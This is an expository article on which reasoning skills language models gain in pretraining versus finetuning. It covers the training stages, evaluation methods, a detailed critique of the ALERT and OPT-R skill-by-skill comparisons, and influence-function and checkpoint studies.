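# Which reasoning skills language models learn in pretraining and which in finetuning

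## Training stages, reasoning skills and what it means to acquire one

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers train such a model in stages. The first stage, pretraining, uses trillions of tokens of general text and most of the computing power. Later stages use much less data and fit the model to particular uses, such as answering questions or solving problems step by step. A finished model can do many things that look like reasoning, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, completing an analogy, or working out where an object is after several moves. Researchers disagree about how much of this ability comes from pretraining and how much from the later stages, partly because a partly trained model is hard to test. A low score may mean that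 the model lacks a skill, or only that it hasn't yet been trained to answer in the expected form.

### The stages

In pretraining, the network starts from random weights, and the training procedure adjusts them to make the actual next token of each text more probable. For a text of T tokens the procedure minimises

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where θ stands for the weights. Nothing in this formula refers to reasoning. If reasoning improves, it does so because some tokens are hard to predict without it, such as the final figure in a worked sum. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, list the contents of one such run: 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76 percent came from web pages, 14 percent from academic PDFs and 7 percent from code repositories. Mathematical web pages, scientific papers with their formulas and Wikipedia made up the rest.

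Mid-training keeps the pretraining objective but changes the data. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists mathematics, coding, reasoning and the handling of long documents as the usual targets. Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens, of which about 19 percent were synthetic mathematics, 8 percent were reasoning written out by other models, and 6 percent were instructions paired with answers. The term "mid-training" reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024 (*OctoThinker*, 2025), and it has no standard definition (*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, 2025). A "base model" is a model that has been through pretraining and, where there is any, mid-training.

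Supervised finetuning uses pairs of an input x and a desired output y, and minimises −log p(y | x) averaged over the pairs. The prediction task is the same as before, but usually only the output counts towards the loss. *ZGCM-1* (2026), the report on an open model with 7 billion parameters, describes a finetuning set of 4.9 million examples in which user messages and the results of tool calls serve only as context. Chain-of-thought finetuning uses the same loss, but its outputs include the reasoning steps. For a problem in which a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more, ordinary finetuning might train the model to write "9", while chain-of-thought finetuning trains it to write that 23 − 20 is 3, that 3 + 6 is 9, and that the answer is therefore 9.

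Reinforcement learning needs problems and a checker, and no model answers to copy. The model writes its own attempts, the checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. For ZGCM-1, a mathematics answer earned a reward only if it was correct, while code earned the fraction of tests that it passed. The developers sampled 8 or 16 attempts per problem and compared each attempt with the others. A problem on which every attempt earned the same reward gave no signal, so they replaced it. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, write the usual objective as

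$$\max_q\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[R(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_0).$$

Here R is the reward, p₀ is the model before this stage and q is the model after it. The KL term measures how far q has moved from p₀, and a larger β penalizes that movement more.

Post-training consists of supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning, and their order varies. ZGCM-1 went through supervised finetuning first. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of six open models from the Institute of Foundation Models. The largest went through reinforcement learning and then a last round of supervised finetuning.

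### What pretraining data now contains

The two-stage picture, with general text first and tasks later, dates from a time when it was roughly true. *ALERT* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022), an early skill-by-skill comparison of pretrained and finetuned models, explained some of its results by noting that "the pretraining data consists only of plain text". This was a slight simplification even for the model it studied, Meta's OPT, whose corpus of books, news, web pages and Reddit threads also included DM Mathematics, a collection of machine-generated school problems with answers. Still, "plain text" described the pretraining data of 2022 much better than it describes that of 2026.

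Pretraining can now include a large amount of written-out reasoning. About 10 trillion of K2-Horizon's pretraining tokens are synthetic, and nearly 17 percent of the corpus consists of problem-solving with the reasoning written out. The developers collected some 250 million mathematics problems, had two other models solve them, and joined each problem, its reasoning and its answer into one document. By comparison, the finetuning data in ALERT held about 112,000 mathematics problems. The developers did something similar with 259 million programming tasks. They also added 8.1 million dialogues in which one model tutors another, and 8.6 million instructions with checkable requirements, such as a word limit, each followed by reasoning and a response. They included most of the solutions without checking them, arguing that a document with a wrong final answer still holds thousands of tokens of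 valid steps.

After mid-training and before any post-training, the largest K2-Horizon model scored 92.5 percent on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. This score is weak evidence about what a model can learn from ordinary text, because the model had already been trained on instructions, conversations and records of models using tools. The K2-Horizon report warns against comparing its mid-training checkpoints directly with other base models for the same reason.

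Developers differ on where to put such material. Ettinger and colleagues saved question-and-answer and chat data for stages after pretraining, partly because it moves benchmark scores so much that it obscures the effect of everything else. Their pretraining checkpoints are therefore closer to the 2022 sense of "pretrained" than their base model is. The previous generation, OLMo 2, already had 17 billion tokens of Flan in its mid-training pool, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026). Flan is a collection of existing language tasks, including entailment, rewritten as instructions.

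*It's All Training* (2026) goes furthest in combining the training stages. Its models learn from a synthetic corpus, built from 58,698 Wikipedia articles, that already includes instructions and reasoning, and they undergo no supervised finetuning or reinforcement learning. Their skills therefore can't be attributed to separate pretraining and finetuning stages, though researchers can still ask which data a skill came from.

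### Ten reasoning skills

The names for reasoning skills have stayed fairly stable even as the data has changed. The ten names below come from the ALERT benchmark, as do the logical and mathematical items. The other items are illustrations.

| Skill | What an item requires | Example, with answer |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | Everyday knowledge that the text leaves unstated | Should you carry hot soup in a thermos or a colander? (A thermos) |
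| Spatial | Working out where things are | The cup is left of the plate and the plate is left of the jug. Is the cup left of the jug? (Yes) |
| Textual entailment | Judging whether a text supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open | Text: "Ana sold her only car on Monday." Statement: "Ana has never owned a car." (Contradicted) |
| Analogical | Carrying a relation over to a new pair | Glove is to hand as sock is to what? (Foot) |
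| Abductive | Finding the likeliest explanation | One car in a dry street is dripping wet. Why? (Someone has just washed it) |
| Deductive | Drawing a conclusion that must hold if the premises do | All herons are birds. No bird is a mammal. Is a heron a mammal? (No) |
| Causal | Linking a cause to its effect | The freezer lost power for two days. What happened to the ice cream? (It melted) |
| Logical | Handling formal rules and symbols | Txy means "x teaches y". Write "David teaches Chris". (Tdc) |
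| Mathematical | Calculating or handling quantities | A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6. How many are left? (9) |
| Argument | Seeing how a reason bears on a claim | Claim: "Ban cars downtown." Reason: "Shops would lose customers." (Against) |

These categories overlap. The heron item could also count as logical, and the ice cream item requires commonsense knowledge as well as causal reasoning. A skill label reflects someone's judgment of what an item mainly requires, and people can disagree about that.

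### How researchers test a base model

A base model continues text, so it may not answer a question, because on the web one question often follows another. Testers therefore usually use few-shot prompting, placing a few solved examples before the test item so that the natural continuation is an answer in the same style. They then score the model in one of two ways.

The first is to compare likelihoods. The tester computes the probability that the model assigns to each answer option, given the prompt, and counts the item as correct if the right option is the most probable. Long options have lower probabilities because they contain more tokens, so testers often correct for length. In a common variant, the prompt labels the options A to D and the tester compares only the probabilities of the letters. This also requires the model to connect each letter with its option. Some tests use no wrong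 options. Ettinger and colleagues score their small trial models in bits per byte, the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer divided by its length in bytes. Small models often score no better than chance on mathematics and multiple-choice tests, and this measure can show progress before those scores improve.

The second way is to let the model write a response. A program then searches the response for an answer and compares it with the correct one, sometimes requiring an exact match and sometimes ignoring capitalization and punctuation.

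The two methods can disagree about the same model and the same item, because the likelihood test compares the right answer only with the wrong option, while the generation test compares it with everything else the model might write. Suppose a base model is given the soup question from the table with no solved examples in the prompt, and it assigns "a thermos" a probability of 0.02 as the next words and "a colander" a probability of 0.0001 (the numbers are invented). The likelihood test marks the item correct, since the right option is 200 times as probable as the wrong one. But about 98 percent of the probability is on other continuations, such as a second question about soup or the opening of a recipe. If the model writes its most likely continuation, the output contains no answer and the item scores zero.

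Something similar happened during the development of Olmo 3, when Ettinger and colleagues tried adding instruction data to mid-training together with the special markers that separate the turns of a chat. The resulting model scored 0 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, while a version trained without the markers scored 49.43. The model had begun to print the markers in its answers, and its score dropped mainly because the scoring program failed to read answers containing them. When ordinary words replaced the markers, the score was 46.02.

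A model that scores zero because it can't follow the answer format may also lack the skill being tested. *It's All Training* reports on two models of 600 million parameters, one pretrained on Wikipedia and the other on educational PDFs. Neither gave valid multiple-choice answers, so the researchers finetuned both on about 100 million tokens of conversations and exam-style questions to teach them the format. The models then scored 24.0 and 25.6 percent on MMLU, a four-option exam test where guessing yields 25 percent. Teaching them the format therefore revealed no skill that MMLU could detect.

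### Acquisition and elicitation

A training stage produces acquisition if it gives the model an ability it could not show before under any reasonable test, and elicitation if it makes the model reliably show an ability it already had. In the GSM8K case, training that stopped the stray markers would have been elicitation, because it would have raised the score by about 49 points without teaching the model any arithmetic.

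This definition depends heavily on what counts as "any reasonable test". Language models give almost every string of tokens some probability above zero, so in a strict sense a base model can already produce any answer. Li and Liu, who use "creation" for what others call acquisition, propose a practical limit, which they call the model's accessible support: the set of behaviours it can produce within a finite budget of sampling, search and training. What falls within this limit depends on the budget. In the soup example, a single sample is right 2 percent of the time, but the chance that at least one of 100 samples is right (pass@k, with k = 100) is about 87 percent.

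The mathematics of reinforcement learning shows how large a gain elicitation can produce. The distribution that maximises the objective given earlier is

$$q^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

which means that training multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that depends on its reward. Give "a thermos" a reward of 1 and everything else 0, and set β to 0.1. The factor for the right answer is then about 22,000, and its probability goes from 0.02 to 0.998. On a test this looks like a move from ignorance to mastery, although the answer was within reach all along. Had the starting probability been one in a billion, the same factor would have lifted it only to about 0.00002. Real training approaches this optimum at best, and it would almost never sample the one-in-a-billion answer in the first place.

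Li and Liu also argue that the name of a training method doesn't show whether it adds new behaviour or reweights behaviour the base model already has. Supervised finetuning, though usually thought of as imitation, can add behaviour that the base model would never have produced if the examples come from a stronger model or a long search. Reinforcement learning is associated with discovery, but it mostly reweights existing behaviour when β, the weight on the KL penalty, is high.

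This is why one benchmark score, or even a pair of scores from before and after finetuning, is not enough to distinguish the two. Suppose finetuning raises a model's score on an entailment test from 30 to 60 percent. The model may have learned to judge entailment. It may already have been able to judge entailment and only learned to reply with one of the three permitted words. Or right answers that used to appear in one sample out of ten may now appear in most. Distinguishing these cases requires further tests on the base model, with other prompts, likelihood scoring and many samples per item.

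Another approach is to finetune the base model briefly and then test it. The ZGCM-1 developers evaluated their checkpoints directly and after a short round of supervised finetuning, and treated the second result as a measure of what finetuning could elicit. But a finetuning set large enough to teach the model the format may also teach it some of the skill. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) offers operational definitions meant to separate teaching from elicitation. There is no agreed measure yet, and Li and Liu say that their notion of accessible support has no unique estimator.

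Passing one fair test is enough to show that a base model already had a skill. Showing that finetuning supplied the skill takes more evidence, because the base model must fail every reasonable test. Most published comparisons have tried only one or two.

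## An early comparison of pretrained and finetuned models, skill by skill

The ten skill names come from ALERT, a study of where models' reasoning skills come from, which Yu and colleagues at Meta AI posted in December 2022. In the version published at the ACL conference in July 2023, they conclude that models learn textual entailment, abductive reasoning and analogical reasoning more in finetuning than in pretraining. In the body of the paper, they add that models can learn commonsense and spatial reasoning in pretraining. Their measurements are useful, but they support these conclusions much less well than the abstract suggests, mostly for reasons visible in the study's own tables.

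### Six models and twenty test datasets

Yu and colleagues compared three versions of OPT at two sizes, 1.3 billion and 13 billion parameters: the pretrained model, a version finetuned on questions with answers only, and a version finetuned on the same questions with explanations added. They called the last kind chain-of-thought finetuning, but in their prompts and sample outputs the explanation comes after the answer, in the form "the answer is X because Y". The model therefore can't use the explanation to work out its answer, so the results have little bearing on models that reason before they answer.

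The finetuning data came from ten existing datasets with a listed total of 860,166 training examples. GSM8K, AQUA-RAT and MATH contain mathematics problems. ECQA, CoS-E and StrategyQA contain everyday questions, CoQA has questions about a passage, and ProofWriter has puzzles with stated facts and rules. e-SNLI has pairs of sentences to judge for entailment. WinoWhy, the smallest, gives reasons for the answers to commonsense questions. By the authors' labels, these datasets cover six of the ten skills, leaving out spatial, analogical, argument and deductive reasoning. A gain on one of those four would suggest that finetuning on some skills helps with others.

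The team tested the models on 20 datasets from *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022), a public collection of 1,616 language tasks. They dropped tasks with long inputs, tasks that depend heavily on their instructions and tasks that people do badly. They also dropped every task on which the pretrained 13B model scored 5 or less out of 100. This last filter made the benchmark usable for weak models, but it would also remove tasks that test a skill pretraining had left out entirely, because the pretrained model would score near zero on them.

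The comparison used five prompt templates for each model and dataset. All five contained solved examples, and four included explanations in those examples. The templates also differed in whether they stated the task's instructions, asked for a short explanation or added "let's think step by step". By default, a model's score on a dataset was its best score across the five templates.

The models wrote their answers out, and Yu and colleagues scored the text by exact match, by a relaxed match that ignores details such as punctuation, and by ROUGE-L, their main measure, which gives partial credit for shared wording. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, though not necessarily side by side. If that sequence has L words, the output has m and the reference has n, the usual form of the score is

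$$F=\frac{2PR}{P+R},\qquad P=\frac{L}{m},\quad R=\frac{L}{n}.$$

One solved example in the ALERT prompts is "How do you wear a bracelet?", with the answer "Put it on around your wrist". The wrong answer "Put it on around your neck" shares five of six words with it and would score 83 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, while the correct answer "On the wrist" would score 44. Wang and colleagues found that ROUGE-L ranks models much as accuracy does on classification tasks, where the permitted answers are a few fixed labels. Such misscoring is a bigger problem for open questions, where a model can raise its score by learning the length and phrasing of the reference answers.

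### The scores, and how much the prompt format affected them

Finetuning with explanations raised the average ROUGE-L score across all 20 datasets by 3.89 percent for the 1.3B model and 15.22 percent for the 13B model, using the best template for each dataset. Finetuning on answers alone was less reliable and sometimes made a model score lower than its pretrained version. On logical reasoning, for instance, the 1.3B model lost 3.5 ROUGE-L points.

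Entailment, abductive and analogical reasoning improved in all four finetuned models. Logical and causal reasoning improved in the models finetuned with explanations, but not consistently in those finetuned on answers alone. Commonsense and spatial reasoning improved little with either kind of finetuning.

Some of the losses reflected how answers were formatted. The answer-only models scored below the pretrained ones under exact match, but above them under relaxed match, which is more lenient about details such as punctuation and spacing. The pretrained models and those finetuned with explanations usually copied the answer pattern of the solved examples, but the answer-only models had trouble with patterns they hadn't seen in finetuning. Scores varied least across templates for the pretrained models and most for the answer-only models. Yu and colleagues concluded that finetuning makes models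 overfit to the templates of the finetuning data, and that finetuning with explanations reduces this overfitting but doesn't eliminate it. This is probably the study's most solid result, since it doesn't depend on anyone's judgment about which skill a dataset tests.

Taking the best score from five templates favours a model whose results vary. A model that scores 30 with every template has a best score of 30, while one that scores 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 has the same average but a best score of 40. Finetuning widened the spread between templates, so the best-template scores may overstate its benefits, though Yu and colleagues also reported averages over the templates.

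The pretrained models also had format problems. Yu and colleagues note that they tended to produce long, repetitive explanations. When asked what one can measure with a ruler, for example, the 1.3B model wrote about feelings and emotions and repeated itself 249 times. Finetuning that stops models from writing this way will raise a score based on word overlap, whether or not it improves reasoning.

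### The check for memorization

To check whether the gains came from the finetuned models having seen similar data, Yu and colleagues measured how much vocabulary each test dataset shared with the finetuning data. The overlap was below 10 percent for ten datasets, between 10 and 30 percent for three, and above 30 percent for seven. Gains did not rise consistently with overlap. The models finetuned with explanations did best in the middle group, though it has only three datasets. The team took this to mean that the models were not simply memorizing their finetuning data.

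Single-word overlap is a poor measure for this purpose. The lowest figure, 0.38 percent, belongs to a dataset from the bAbI collection, with items such as "Mary travelled to the hallway" followed by a question about where Mary is. Nearly all of these words must occur somewhere in 860,000 finetuning examples, so the figure is probably low because bAbI uses few different words, not because the words are unfamiliar. The measure also ignores the form of the task. A model can learn from e-SNLI to answer with "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral", which will help on any other test with the same three answers, even if the sentences share no vocabulary. The check is evidence against the simplest kind of memorization, in which gains follow shared words, but it can't rule out gains from practice on the same kind of task.

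### How the authors decided what pretraining teaches

Yu and colleagues attribute the pattern of gains to the content of the pretraining data. They think a model can't easily learn entailment, abduction or analogy from plain text, but can learn commonsense and spatial reasoning. To support this, they matched skills to the corpora in OPT's training data, assigning commonsense to Wikipedia, for example, and spatial and deductive reasoning to a corpus called Stories. They based these matches on what each corpus seemed likely to contain. They don't report searching the corpora for examples of a skill or comparing models trained with and without a given corpus.

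The Stories assignment shows how unreliable this is. Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, built the corpus to improve performance on Winograd schemas, which are questions about what a pronoun refers to. For example, it takes everyday knowledge to see that "it" means the trophy in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". Trinh and Le scored web documents by how many short word sequences they shared with these questions and kept the top 0.1 percent, nearly a million documents. They called the corpus Stories because most of these documents were narratives. *RoBERTa* (2019), from which OPT's developers took the corpus, also describes it as filtered to match the style of Winograd schemas.

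Trinh and Le also measured the effect of training on Stories. A single word-level model trained on it answered 62.6 percent of 273 Winograd questions correctly, compared with 61.5 percent for a combination of ten models trained on other text. This was direct evidence that Stories helps with a commonsense test, but ALERT assigned the corpus to spatial and deductive reasoning. WinoWhy, the only finetuning dataset labelled abductive, consists of reasons for the answers to Winograd questions. OPT had therefore trained on text selected for its resemblance to Winograd questions before it was finetuned on WinoWhy.

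The other corpora are no easier to sort. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) lists about 180 billion tokens of training text, including general web pages, patents, film subtitles, technology discussions and the longest chain of comments from each of many Reddit threads. People in such discussions explain why things happened, draw comparisons and contradict one another. The list doesn't show how much a model learns from this, but it gives no reason to think that abduction, analogy and entailment are missing from the text.

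Researchers could at least partly measure the overlap between test questions and pretraining data. *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks* (Emami, Trischler and colleagues, 2020) compared test questions with the pretraining corpora of several models. Many questions overlapped considerably with the training text, and models were significantly less accurate on those with minimal overlap. Yu and colleagues measured overlap only between the finetuning data and the tests, so their study has no comparable evidence about pretraining.

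Without such evidence, the argument is nearly circular. Yu and colleagues say that finetuning helps most when the skills it teaches differ most from those in the pretraining data, but the main sign that a skill was missing from pretraining is that finetuning helped. The flat scores are just as ambiguous, since commonsense may have gained little because OPT had already learned it or because neither stage taught it well.

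### What the skill averages contain

The ten skill scores are averages over small, overlapping groups of datasets. In the table below, an asterisk marks a dataset that counts under two skills. The last column gives the total number of training examples listed for all finetuning datasets with the same label. A finetuning dataset with several labels counts under each.

| Skill | Test datasets in ALERT | Finetuning examples with this label |
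|---|---|---|
| Textual entailment | ANLI round 2\*, ANLI round 3\*, CB\*, GLUE entailment | 658,014 |
| Causal | ANLI round 2\*, ANLI round 3\*, CB\*, plausible result generation | 69,810 |
| Commonsense | PIQA\*, CommonGen\*, SciQ, OpenBookQA | 569,269 |
| Spatial | PIQA\*, bAbI, ToM-QA | 0 |
| Analogical | CommonGen\*, BARD | 0 |
| Abductive | TellMeWhy | 273 |
| Deductive | ROCStories | 0 |
| Logical | Repeat-copy logic, MMLU formal logic\* | 619,177 |
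| Mathematical | MMLU formal logic\*, two SemEval sets | 112,440 |
| Argument | Stance classification, consequence classification | 0 |

The test labels began as descriptions that 88 volunteers gave to tasks when contributing them to Wang and colleagues' collection. Reviewers for that collection mainly checked whether the instructions were clear. Yu and colleagues found that some of the skill labels were wrong and corrected them by hand. They write that they kept only the predominant skill for each task, but six of the 20 datasets are listed under two skills.

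**Entailment and causal reasoning** share three of their four datasets. If each dataset counts equally, the gains on the shared three cancel when one compares the two skills, which leaves

$$\text{gain}_{\text{entailment}}-\text{gain}_{\text{causal}}=\tfrac14\left(\text{gain}_{\text{GLUE}}-\text{gain}_{\text{plausible result}}\right).$$

The answer-only models improved consistently on entailment but not on causal reasoning. This contrast must come entirely from the two datasets that the skills don't share, so it is not good evidence that finetuning teaches one skill but not the other. One of the shared datasets, CB, also has only 56 validation examples. Zhang and colleagues had seen the scores of both OPT and GPT-3 on CB change unpredictably with model size, and they suspected that the small validation set was the cause.

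Entailment scores rose because most of the finetuning examples trained the same task. e-SNLI supplies 549,367 of the listed examples, or about 64 percent, and uses the same three-way classification as ANLI. The team also chose which checkpoint of each model to test by its performance on three development datasets, including round 1 of ANLI, and rounds 2 and 3 are among the tests. The higher scores therefore don't show that pretraining had failed to teach the skill.

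Much of the gain could come from learning the answer labels, as one sample item suggests. The text advises blowing your nose gently to relieve congestion, and the models must judge the statement "strike a pose to fix your nose", for which the reference answer is "contradiction". The pretrained 13B model wrote "Yes", and the pretrained 1.3B model wrote "Modified Contradiction". Three of the four finetuned models answered "contradiction". One of these, the 1.3B model finetuned with explanations, justified its answer with remarks about someone called Nastai, who doesn't appear in the text. A single item proves little, but here finetuning clearly taught the models which words to answer with, and the explanation shows no sign of better judgment.

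**Analogical reasoning** is the most interesting case because no finetuning dataset has that label, so a gain suggests transfer. But half of the score comes from CommonGen, where the model writes a sentence using given words, and the same dataset makes up a quarter of the commonsense score. An 8-point gain on CommonGen alone would raise analogical reasoning by 4 points and commonsense by 2. The paper's totals of 14 datasets for skills covered in finetuning and 6 for held-out skills are only correct if CommonGen is in the first group. The evidence for transfer to a held-out skill therefore depends heavily on BARD.

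BARD tests a narrow kind of analogy, in which the model supplies the consequence of an action. For "throw : fly. aspire : ?", the answer is "attain". The published task definition, *task1152 bard analogical reasoning causation*, asks for a single verb without further explanation, whereas four of ALERT's five templates contain examples with explanations. Yu and colleagues print outputs for only one BARD item, "throw : fly. ignite : ?", where the answer is "burn". All six models got it wrong. The two pretrained models offered "move" and "evaporate", while each of the four finetuned models repeated a verb from the prompt. Average scores on BARD may still have risen, but a relative gain can leave a model far from competent.

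**Abductive reasoning** is tested with one dataset, TellMeWhy, which asks why something happened in a short story and compares the model's free-form answer with a reference. Only 273 finetuning examples, about 0.03 percent of the total, are labelled abductive. Such a small set could have taught a general skill, but there are likelier explanations for any improvement. CoQA supplied nearly 109,000 examples of answering questions about a passage, which is close to what TellMeWhy requires. Finetuning may also have taught the models to write answers of about the right length. One dataset isn't enough to separate these possibilities from better abduction. Deductive reasoning has the same problem, since it is also tested with a single dataset, ROCStories, whose makers describe it as a collection of commonsense stories.

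**Commonsense and spatial reasoning** share PIQA, a set of practical questions about everyday tasks, so their two flat results are not independent. Some PIQA items have little to do with space. One item printed under both labels is about an easy way to complete levels in a video game, and its reference answer is to look up cheat codes. The commonsense result also counts against using the labels to infer what finetuning teaches. Commonsense barely improved despite more than 569,000 finetuning examples with that label, mostly from e-SNLI, while abductive reasoning improved with 273 examples and analogical reasoning improved with none. OPT may already have learned commonsense in pretraining, as Yu and colleagues would argue, but it's at least as plausible that a label shared by e-SNLI and PIQA doesn't identify a single skill.

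### A second test with a different scoring method

A companion study, *OPT-R* (AlKhamissi, Verma and colleagues, 2023), gives some idea of which results depend on these choices. The team, all of whom also co-wrote the published version of ALERT, finetuned OPT at 1.3, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters on eight of the same ten datasets, leaving out MATH and WinoWhy. They tested the models on 57 tasks, only two of which were in ALERT, and chose tasks whose metadata named a single reasoning skill. They compared the likelihoods of the permitted answers instead of having the models write their own. They made this comparison in four ways and kept the most accurate method for each task. They argued that this measures reasoning better than generated answers, which also depend on the prompt template and the sampling method.

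The table shows percent accuracy, averaged over the three model sizes and two kinds of few-shot prompt. The abductive and spatial rows are averages of the results AlKhamissi and colleagues report for the two prompts.

| Skill | Pretrained | Answer-only finetuning | Finetuning with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual entailment | 42.6 | 47.2 | 51.6 |
| Entailment tasks labelled deductive | 36.0 | 29.0 | 29.4 |
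| Analogical | 49.0 | 62.9 | 60.8 |
| Abductive | 35.0 | 35.7 | 34.8 |
| Commonsense | 33.4 | 29.7 | 28.8 |
| Spatial | 45.6 | 50.8 | 49.4 |

The entailment gain reappears. Because the models only had to rank the permitted answers, learning to print the right label can't explain all of it, but practice on e-SNLI could. Even within this family of models, the gain doesn't extend to every kind of entailment, since accuracy fell by about 7 points on the three entailment tasks labeled deductive.

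Analogical reasoning rose by 12 to 14 points on two tasks that ALERT hadn't used, again with no finetuning data under that label. ALERT's result is therefore less likely to be a quirk of CommonGen or ROUGE-L, though the two studies cover only four datasets, which have little in common beyond the label. ALERT's gain in abductive reasoning, measured on one dataset, did not carry over to the one abductive dataset in the second study. The second study also left out WinoWhy, so the difference could come from the task, the scoring or the 273 missing examples.

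Spatial accuracy rose by 4 or 5 points, but this was not among the statistically significant gains. Commonsense accuracy fell significantly, which fits the view that finetuning on these datasets adds little to it. The fall also suggests that the pretrained model had some commonsense ability to lose, but only if it scored above chance. AlKhamissi and colleagues don't give the chance level for their commonsense tasks, which could have up to ten possible answers, so the pretrained score of 33.4 percent is hard to interpret.

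## What pretraining teaches, and in what order

Yu and colleagues inferred what OPT had learned in pretraining from descriptions of its corpora. Researchers can now study this more directly by estimating which pretraining documents made a particular answer more probable, or by testing checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save at intervals during training. The estimates suggest that models learn simple mathematical procedures from documents that apply them to other numbers. The checkpoint tests show that models trained on different data master simple tasks in a broadly similar order, though how similar depends on how one defines mastery.

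### How text can teach a procedure

A model can complete a worked sum by calculating the answer or by recalling it from the training data. A recalled answer should depend heavily on the few documents that contain that sum, while a calculated answer should depend a little on each of many documents that use the same method with other numbers. Those documents should help with every question of that type.

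Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for these traces in the pretraining data of two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. The exact way to measure a document's influence is to remove it, train the model again and compare the results, which nobody can afford to do for millions of documents. Influence functions estimate the outcome instead. Let ε be a small extra weight on document x in the training loss, and let f be the log-probability of the answer under study. Then

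$$\frac{df}{d\varepsilon}=-\nabla f(\theta^*)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(x,\theta^*),$$

where θ\* stands for the trained weights and L(x, θ\*) is the loss on the document. Training on the document moves the weights roughly along −∇L, while ∇f is the direction that makes the answer more probable. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and it accounts for how firmly the rest of the data fixes the weights in each direction. A document has a high positive influence when the two directions agree after this correction.

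For a model with 7 billion parameters, H would have 7 billion rows, so Ruis and colleagues approximated it with EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent, and applied this only to the feed-forward layers. They scored 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, about 2.5 billion tokens, against 80 questions per model. To check the method, they removed influential documents from the finetuning data of a 7-billion-parameter model and trained it again. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

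Half of the questions asked for facts, such as the height of the tallest mountain. The other half were simple mathematics problems that the models solved in written steps. The smaller model solved two-step arithmetic problems such as (7 − 4) × 7, the larger one solved linear equations, and both calculated the slope of a line through two points. The team used only problem types that a model got right at least 80 percent of the time.

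The results were mostly what we would expect if the models were using a procedure. A document's influence on one mathematics question usually predicted its influence on others of the same type, but this was mostly not true for factual questions. The correlation also mostly disappeared for control questions that looked like the mathematics problems but required no reasoning, although the formatting of the steps seemed to explain some of the correlation between mathematics questions. The models also relied less on each individual document for mathematics than for facts.

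Ruis and colleagues then searched the 500 most influential documents for each question. They found the answer for 55 percent of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30 percent with the larger one, but for only 7.4 percent of the mathematics questions with the smaller model and none with the larger. But documents that explained how to calculate a slope, in code or formulas, were among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger. One was a JavaScript function for the equation of a line, which includes the step m = (y2 − y1) / (x2 − x1) and none of the numbers in the questions. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, supplied about ten times as many of the top documents as chance would predict. Code was also overrepresented among the documents that made the models' answers less probable, and the team did not determine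 which kinds of code help and which hurt.

This is good evidence that models can learn a mathematical procedure from text that applies it to other numbers. It is weaker evidence that they don't retrieve stored answers, because the sample may have held few answers for some problem types. When Ruis and colleagues searched part of the sample, they found documents outside the top 500 that answered individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but they found such answers for only three steps in the slope and equation questions. The models could also depend on rare documents that the sample missed, though the team considers this unlikely because the influential documents they found were clearly relevant and the sums were very simple.

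The method also leaves out finetuning. The team generated the answers with finetuned versions of the two models but calculated the documents' effects on the base models, assuming that finetuning doesn't change a document's influence. The study therefore can't show how much finetuning helped the models solve the problems in reliable written steps. It covers only simple mathematics, so it doesn't settle Yu and colleagues' claims about entailment, abduction and analogy.

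### Early tests of BERT and RoBERTa

Researchers tried to separate the effects of pretraining from those of finetuning before models could write out solutions. BERT and RoBERTa learn to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, so a tester can blank out a word and compare the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. *oLMpics* (Talmor, Elazar and colleagues, 2019) introduced eight reasoning tasks, most of them in this form. In one, the model had to choose "younger" or "older" to complete a sentence comparing a 21-year-old with a 35-year-old. Without finetuning, the large version of RoBERTa was right 98 percent of the time and the large version of BERT 50 percent, which is chance.

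Talmor and colleagues also finetuned the models on up to 4,000 examples, and again on a version with almost all the language removed, which left only two numbers and a blank to fill with a nonsense word. RoBERTa learned the full version but stayed at chance on the stripped one. Finetuning alone could have taught it both, so its success depended on what it had learned about language in pretraining. But RoBERTa could compare ages only between about 15 and 105, which suggests that it hadn't learned to compare numbers in general. On four of the eight tasks, every model did poorly.

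In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) repeated RoBERTa's pretraining and tested about 62 checkpoints. On probes of grammar and word classes, 97 percent of the improvement came in the first 20 percent of training. On most tests of facts and commonsense, the model took more than half of training to reach 97 percent of its best score. On several of the reasoning tasks from *oLMpics*, it learned little or nothing. That result may have more to do with the model than with pretraining in general, because the team trained RoBERTa's smaller version on about 46 billion tokens, roughly one percent of what the ZGCM-1 developers used for a 7-billion-parameter model.

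### The order in which simple tasks emerge

Models with quite different designs go through similar phases in how they predict single words. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, analysed more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The models' predictions first resembled word frequencies and later the statistics of longer and longer word sequences. Word frequency, sequence statistics and a word's similarity in meaning to its context explained up to 98 percent of the variation in predictions. This doesn't rule out reasoning, since few words in ordinary text depend on it.

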